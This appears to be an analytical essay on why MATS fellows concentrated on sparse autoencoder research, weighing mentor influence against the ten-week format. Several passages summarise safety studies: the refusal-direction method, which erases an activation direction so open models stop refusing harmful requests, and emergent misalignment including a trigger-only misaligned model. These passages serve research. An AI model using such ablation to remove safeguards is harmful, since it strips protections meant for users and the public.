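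Akash also objected to treating fellows' interests as fixed, arguing that they were "a function of the program and its selection process". He thought MATS had given too much weight to interpretability and too little to governance, whereas ERA, another fellowship, planned for two thirds of its fellows to work on governance or its technical side. Kidd answered that MATS had tried to recruit governance mentors but couldn't find enough of them. It had approached seven before the summer of 2023, and only one was interested. Before the next two programs it contacted another 25 and heard from seven more people who were willing. Kidd did concede that fellows might want to continue their current research because MATS had selected them so strongly for it.

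Both sides were discussing broad fields such as interpretability and governance. An applicant can want to do interpretability without caring whether it involves SAEs, linear probes or activation patching. Applicants' interest can explain why so many of them applied to mentors like Nanda, but a mentor could more easily influence the choice among these methods. In the winter of 2023-24, Nanda influenced it through his lectures, his reading list and his decisions about who continued.

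Having so many fellows under one mentor also meant that a misjudgement would affect more people. If a typical mentor had been too optimistic about SAEs, about three fellows would have been affected, whereas Nanda's opinion affected ten, plus up to 34 other people in his training phase. Even if he had good scientific reasons for his view, the resulting projects relied largely on that view being right and were less varied than MATS wanted.

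## Where the explanations part: comparisons that could tell them apart

In the winter of 2023-24, fellows had little time, encouraging early results and, in Nanda's group, a mentor who wanted SAE projects. An SAE project from that winter therefore fits all three explanations. Fellows who worked on something else in the same weeks are a more useful comparison, as are later cohorts, who had about as much time but joined when people thought less of SAEs.

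### Other projects in the same ten weeks

MATS's *Winter 2024* lists 19 papers from the 2023-24 winter cohort, and MATS lists 38 from the following summer. Fifteen of these 57 papers are about SAEs, close relatives such as transcoders, or a proposed substitute for SAEs. The lists leave out projects that never became papers and include some work that fellows did after the program, so they are only a rough guide to what fits into ten weeks.

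One of the other 42 papers came from Nanda's own group. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied how chat models refuse harmful requests. As with a steering vector, they took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction $r$ in the residual stream. To erase it from an activation vector $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that lies along it:

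$$x' = x - (r \cdot x)\,r$$

If $r$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $x$ is (5, 0), the dot product is 3, so $x'$ is (5, 0) − (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to $r$. Erasing the direction made the models stop refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This worked on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, without training a new network. The fellows posted their first results in late April 2024, within days of the first transcoder post.

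*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines a bias in evaluation. Developers often use one language model to grade the output of others, and such a grader tends to score its own text higher. The researchers found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own writing from other models' and people's more often than chance. They then fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow task) to change how well they recognised their own text. Models that recognised their own text better also favoured it more strongly. The paper was public by April 2024.

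*RE-Bench* (2024) needed far more work. It compares AI agents with people on seven research engineering tasks. To get the human results, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Those attempts took 568 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person, not counting the time spent designing the tasks. One of the paper's 23 authors was a MATS fellow.

These are rough scores for the three projects and for BatchTopK, from 1 for a poor fit with a ten-week program to 3 for a good one:

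| Project | Low cost | Ready metrics | Easy to divide | Fast publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 3 (under $40 to train the main SAEs on GPT-2 small) | 3 (L0, reconstruction error) | 3 (one part of the SAE at a time) | 3 (first post during the fellowship) |
| Refusal direction | 3 (no training) | 3 (share of requests refused) | 2 (one model at a time) | 3 (about six weeks after the winter program) |
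| Self-recognition | 2 (queries and fine-tuning) | 3 (accuracy, preference for own text) | 2 (other models and writing tasks) | 3 (about a month after the winter program) |
| RE-Bench | 1 (568 hours of experts' time) | 2 (scores, once the tasks exist) | 3 (seven separate tasks) | 2 (about three months after the summer program) |

BatchTopK scores best, but the refusal project is only one point behind, and someone else might score them equally. The fellowship format can explain why no pair of fellows built something like RE-Bench alone, but not why a pair would choose a new kind of SAE over the refusal project, which was as cheap and quick and was more obviously connected to safety.

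The ten-week schedule didn't rule out slow work either, if a fellow's mentor wanted it. Ali Cataltepe and his mentor Vanessa Kosoy proved results about how long certain abstract machines take to run. They had no score to check along the way to see whether the project was going well.

### Who co-wrote the SAE papers

If mentors set the topics, the SAE papers should cluster under a few of them. The well-known papers do, but the MATS lists are a fairer sample because they include papers that few people have read. This table counts the papers that Nanda, Arthur Conmy or Lee Sharkey co-wrote:

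| | SAE papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda, Conmy or Sharkey among the authors | 12 | 4 |
| None of the three | 3 | 38 |

So three quarters of these mentors' papers were about SAEs, compared with 3 of the remaining 41. Nanda alone co-wrote eight of the fifteen.

Part of this gap exists because all three work on interpretability, and a fellow studying jailbreaks or game theory had little use for an SAE. Adrià Garriga-Alonso's fellows make a better comparison, since he co-wrote three interpretability papers on the winter list, none about SAEs. In one, a fellow took published accounts of how a model performs a task and searched for inputs on which they fail. In another, fellows helped build small transformers with known inner workings, on which researchers can test their methods. The third applied existing tools to Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. The first two needed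 only small models and had clear measures of success, so they shared much of what made SAE projects convenient. So within interpretability, fellows with different mentors did different projects that were similarly manageable in ten weeks.

Aidan Ewart's choice of projects is also suggestive. He was the second author of the 2023 SAE paper by Cunningham and colleagues, so he knew the method better than almost anyone in the winter cohort. MATS lists him as a fellow on two papers from that winter, both co-authored by Stephen Casper. In one, the researchers tested whether a model that had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books still contained information about them. In the other, they trained models to resist attacks on their activations. Ewart could have started an SAE project faster than his peers, but he worked on something else under the same deadline. Familiarity with the method and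 a short deadline weren't enough to keep him on SAEs, though he may just have wanted a change.

### After SAEs lost favour

The calendar hardly changed over the next two years. *Apply to MATS 7.0* gives 6 January to 14 March for the winter of 2025, within two days of the previous year's dates. MATS's *Summer 2025* also describes a ten-week research phase, though a poster session and ten spotlight talks had replaced the talk by every fellow. Nanda also kept trying out about as many people before choosing his fellows. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) lists about 32 places in a five-week exploration phase.

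The ten-week format can't by itself explain why SAE work rose and then fell, because the format stayed the same. SAE work rose from 3 of the 19 papers on the winter list (16%) to 12 of the 38 on the summer list (32%), even though MATS had planned to reduce the share of interpretability that summer. The later fall is harder to quantify, but it is clear in Nanda's group. Nanda said in February 2025 that he was less excited about SAEs, and in September he told newcomers that a fad for incremental SAE research, which he said included some of his own papers, was ending.

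Nanda's list of earlier fads supports a weaker version of the format explanation, in which a short program could keep favouring projects that suit a newcomer with one GPU while the method changed every year or two. Two fads on the list suited such a newcomer: studying tiny networks trained on tasks such as modular addition, and tracing which parts of a small language model perform a given task.

His February 2025 suggestions put reasoning models first and included model diffing, comparing a model before and after fine-tuning to find what changed. In one of the resulting projects, which MATS lists among its summer 2025 research, Uzay Macar and Paul Bogdan looked for "thought anchors", the sentences in a model's written reasoning that most affect its conclusion.

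One way to find such sentences is to delete one, let the model continue from that point many times, and compare the final answers with those from continuations that keep it. If the model answers correctly in 80 of 100 continuations that keep the sentence and 35 of 100 that replace it, the sentence raises the success rate by 45 percentage points. A sentence that makes no difference would score close to zero.

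This can take about as little compute as training SAEs. If a model writes 100 continuations from each sentence of a reasoning text with 100 sentences and 4,000 tokens, on average half the text is left to write, so it generates 100 × 100 × 2,000 = 20 million tokens. At two operations per weight per token, a model with 1.5 billion weights needs about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly half of what Bloom used for one SAE. Twenty texts of this size would take about as many operations as his whole set of twelve. The actual cost would be higher, because GPUs are less efficient at generating text than at training, but a fellow could easily afford it.

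Fellows also studied emergent misalignment, the general bad behaviour that can follow training on insecure code. MATS lists a study of it by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025). When they changed the training data so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the wider misbehaviour didn't appear. A model trained to write insecure code only after a trigger was misaligned only after that trigger. Changing the training data here is as convenient as changing an SAE's sparsity rule, since each change gives a new experiment that another pair of fellows can run separately.

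Some of the projects that replaced SAE work took more effort. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando had used SAEs in *Do I Know This Entity?* to find directions that show whether a model recognises a name. MATS lists them as authors on a later paper that uses simple classifiers, such as linear probes, to detect invented names, dates and citations. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector scored an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.71 for a method that needs more computation because it compares several sampled answers. The researchers used web searches to label which details were false, which they describe as expensive. This fits the format explanation, since the same fellows took on a harder data problem with more time. But they also switched to the kind of tool that usually beats SAEs when someone already knows what to look for.

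| Topic | What a fellow can vary | What the fellow measures | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE variants | place, sparsity rule, loss | L0, reconstruction | training runs |
| Thought anchors | model, problem, type of sentence | change in final answers | generating text |
| Emergent misalignment | training data, trigger, model | share of misaligned answers | fine-tuning |
| Hallucination detection | model, type of claim | AUC | labels |

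Most of the newer projects were therefore still quick to test and easy to vary, but they often involved much larger models. Larger compute budgets explain some of that. AI coding tools probably explain more, because they let fellows get more done in a program of the same length. In September 2025, Nanda thought these tools were a large part of why his recent fellows were so much better than those of six months earlier.

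The same preference for manageable work appeared outside MATS. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his Google DeepMind team moved from reverse-engineering models to safety problems it could test on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real problem. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) characterises this approach by its lightweight tools, such as steering and probing. MATS says that Nanda's 2026 stream starts from what needs to be solved before artificial general intelligence, then picks problems that fellows can "tractably" study on today's models. Nanda's permanent staff made the same move, so the fellows' deadline can't be the main reason for it.

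SAE research also continued elsewhere, so fellows hadn't run out of SAE problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Sparse Coding* estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people worked on this research full time. Nanda co-wrote 12 of the 43 papers it lists, so his fellows lost a prolific SAE mentor when he lost interest.

This history doesn't show whether fellows chose SAE projects on their merits or because of their mentors. Nanda changed his mind partly because of the evidence, so both explanations predict that his fellows would move on from SAEs in 2025. A mentor who stayed enthusiastic despite the negative results would be a better test. If that mentor's fellows kept choosing SAEs while equally well-informed applicants elsewhere avoided them, the mentor would be the more likely cause.

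### What fellows wanted to know about SAEs

A short program could also affect which questions fellows ask about a method. In ten weeks it is easier to modify an SAE and measure the reconstruction than to find out whether SAEs are the right tool at all. The fifteen papers divide by main purpose as follows:

| Main purpose | Winter 2023-24 | Summer 2024 | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| New variant or substitute | 3 | 4 | end-to-end SAEs, transcoders, attention-output SAEs, BatchTopK, Feature Choice and Mutual Choice SAEs, Switch SAEs, ITDA |
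| Evaluation | 0 | 3 | description length, erasing concepts, board games |
| Application | 0 | 4 | unlearning, recognising names, learning from examples in a prompt, steering |
| Critique | 0 | 1 | whether SAEs find basic units |

Some papers could also go in another row. For example, the attention paper by Kissane and colleagues introduced a new place to train SAEs but also applied them to a known calculation.

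Nearly half of the papers offered a new SAE variant or a substitute. Some came close to duplicating each other, but at least one addressed a serious flaw. Mutual Choice SAEs, by Kola Ayonrinde, limit the total number of active latents and share them freely among all tokens, which is essentially the rule in BatchTopK. Both papers came from the summer 2024 cohort. End-to-end SAEs addressed the worry that an ordinary SAE may learn patterns in the text rather than anything the language model uses. Braun, Taylor and colleagues trained the SAE to keep the model's predictions the same when the SAE's output replaced the activations. These SAEs needed fewer active latents than ordinary ones to explain the same amount of the model's performance.

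The evaluation papers questioned the standard measures. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey argued that researchers who reward only sparsity and reconstruction will end up with extremely large dictionaries. They proposed judging an SAE by how briefly it can describe an activation. In a simplified version of their idea, naming one latent in a dictionary of $m$ takes $\log_2 m$ bits, so an activation with $L_0$ active latents takes

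$$\text{bits} = L_0 \log_2 m$$

before adding the latents' values. With 40 active latents from a dictionary of 24,576, the description takes 40 × 14.6, or about 584 bits. A dictionary of 1,048,576 that needs only 36 latents is sparser, but it takes 36 × 20 = 720 bits. On L0 alone the second SAE looks better, and on description length the first does.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found another way to evaluate SAEs when there is no known right answer for most language models. They trained SAEs on language models that had learned from records of chess and Othello games, where the state of the board determines which concepts a good SAE should find, such as a knight on a particular square. Projects like these suited a ten-week fellowship as well as developing a new SAE variant did, because they were small and gave clear scores, yet they could show that the usual metrics were misleading.

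Of the four applications, two compared SAEs directly with another method, according to their abstracts. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from two small Gemma models. Setting the relevant latents to zero didn't work, so they set them to negative values instead. Using several latents at once removed more topics, but the side effects were similar to or worse than those of an existing method. They concluded that SAEs or the ways of using them would have to improve before SAEs could compete. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy had a better result with steering. They used SAEs to measure the side effects of steering vectors, then designed vectors with fewer side effects. These vectors struck a better balance than ordinary ones between changing the model's behaviour and keeping its text coherent.

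All three winter papers introduced variants, but only a third of the summer papers did. With only three winter papers, the change could be chance, but one would expect it as a method matures, and the length of the program can't have caused it. The lists also omit important critical work that MATS fellows co-wrote, including SAEBench and the comparison on 113 datasets by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the format allowed careful tests as well as quick variants.

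Researchers without a ten-week deadline published a similar mix of papers. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists several by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, proposed a way to evaluate SAEs without written explanations, and, with a third author, argued that transcoders beat SAEs. Belrose also worked with two other researchers on a binary variant. If the deadline had strongly shaped fellows' questions, their papers should differ more from those of a group like this. Fellows may have waited too long to compare SAEs with linear probes, but the companies did too.

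### Cancer research and longer grants

Other sciences have had waves of enthusiasm like this without ten-week fellowships. The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied cancer research in the 1980s, when many laboratories turned to oncogenes, genes that can contribute to cancer. In *Constructing "Do-able" Problems in Cancer Research* (1987), she argued that scientists look for problems they can solve with the means they have. A problem is do-able when three levels fit together: the experiment has to work, the laboratory needs the people and equipment for it, and funders, journal editors and colleagues outside the laboratory have to want the result.

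Fujimura's *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988) describes how oncogene research became a bandwagon, meaning that large numbers of people and organisations committed resources to one approach. The theory came as a package with standard tools for working with DNA. Laboratories could learn the tools, apply them to their own questions and expect funders to be interested. Each laboratory that joined made the approach look safer to the next.

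SAEs fit this description closely. Superposition was the theory, and SAELens, Neuronpedia and Bloom's released weights were the standard tools. Forum readers and grantmakers wanted the results. But the scientists Fujimura studied had careers of many years and still chose do-able problems, so her work is evidence against attributing too much to the ten-week deadline. A short program makes the second level more demanding because the fellow has less time, but SAEs could have attracted many researchers without a short deadline. A bandwagon also doesn't imply that the science is bad, since oncogenes turned out to be important in cancer.

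The economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested more directly whether the terms of funding change what scientists do. *Incentives and Creativity* compares two ways of funding US biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people rather than projects, for five years at a time, and is lenient at the first review. Grants from the National Institutes of Health usually last three to five years, require a detailed plan, and may not be renewed if the scientist has little to show.

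The institute picks outstanding scientists, so a simple comparison would overstate its effect. The economists therefore compared how output changed over time for 73 of its investigators and for 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, giving more weight to the award winners who most resembled the investigators. Appointment raised the number of papers by about 40% and roughly doubled the number in the top 1% by citations. The investigators also published more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones, and they moved into newer topics, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

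These results make it plausible that a short program discourages risky projects, but they don't show how large the effect is for MATS. Both groups of biologists had years rather than weeks, and the institute's investigators also gained money, freedom and prestige, so we can't attribute the difference to the longer horizon alone. A newcomer who is still learning to do research may gain less from freedom than an established biologist.

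Citation counts give a crude way to compare the risk of SAE projects with that of other MATS projects. On the program's winter and summer lists, the median SAE paper has 44 citations and the median other paper has 12. Two of the fifteen SAE papers have fewer than five citations, compared with 12 of the other 42. But the two most cited papers, on the refusal direction (502 citations) and self-recognition (449), are both in the non-SAE group. The most cited SAE paper, on transcoders, has 131. SAEs look like a fairly safe choice for a fellow who wanted other researchers to use the work. However, papers on a popular method attract citations because many people are writing about it, whatever its value, and fifteen papers are too few to show that SAE projects were less likely to become a major success.

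### The streetlight objection

A more serious worry is that fellows studied what was easy to study instead of what mattered, which critics call the streetlight effect. One commenter raised this objection with Joseph Bloom, though not about SAEs specifically. The commenter wrote that newcomers should know mainstream AI safety research is easier, better funded and quicker to give feedback than theory, but is also "inevitably streetlighting".

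Bloom answered that he half agreed. He thought people could work on problems closer to the hard part of alignment without leaving interpretability, such as ontology identification, which means finding out what concepts a model uses and how they relate to human ones. But he also thought many people had entered the more legible areas of research without understanding the alignment problem well enough to notice when they were working on what was easiest to study instead of what mattered most.

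His answer narrows the objection, because choosing a tractable problem is a mistake only if solving it doesn't help with the important one. To judge that, someone has to understand the important problem, and a ten-week program leaves little time to learn about it. MATS's strategy discussions and research plan could help, but Nanda's fellows had largely settled on a topic before they wrote the plan.

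Bloom's other comments show why working on the easier questions could seem reasonable to the researchers doing it. He noted that SAEs for a small model of the board game Othello took about ten minutes to train, and recommended the model for regular tests because fast iteration is valuable. In a discussion of the right value for L0, he warned researchers not to "cargo-cult the stat", or chase the number without knowing what it means. He also compared training SAEs at scale to the Human Genome Project, which was too expensive for individual scientists. A fellow could therefore improve SAEs through small, fast experiments while questions that needed a large model and a coordinated team went unstudied.

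The objection is less convincing if it means that convenient work must be irrelevant. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues used simple arithmetic on activations to show how easily someone could remove a safety measure from open models. By 2025, fellows could study models that reasoned in writing or became misaligned after fine-tuning, which fellows using GPT-2 small could not have done two years earlier. More capable models made it possible to study some of the important problems in a short project. Whether a fellow chose one of them still depended on the mentor and on how well the fellow understood the purpose of the research.
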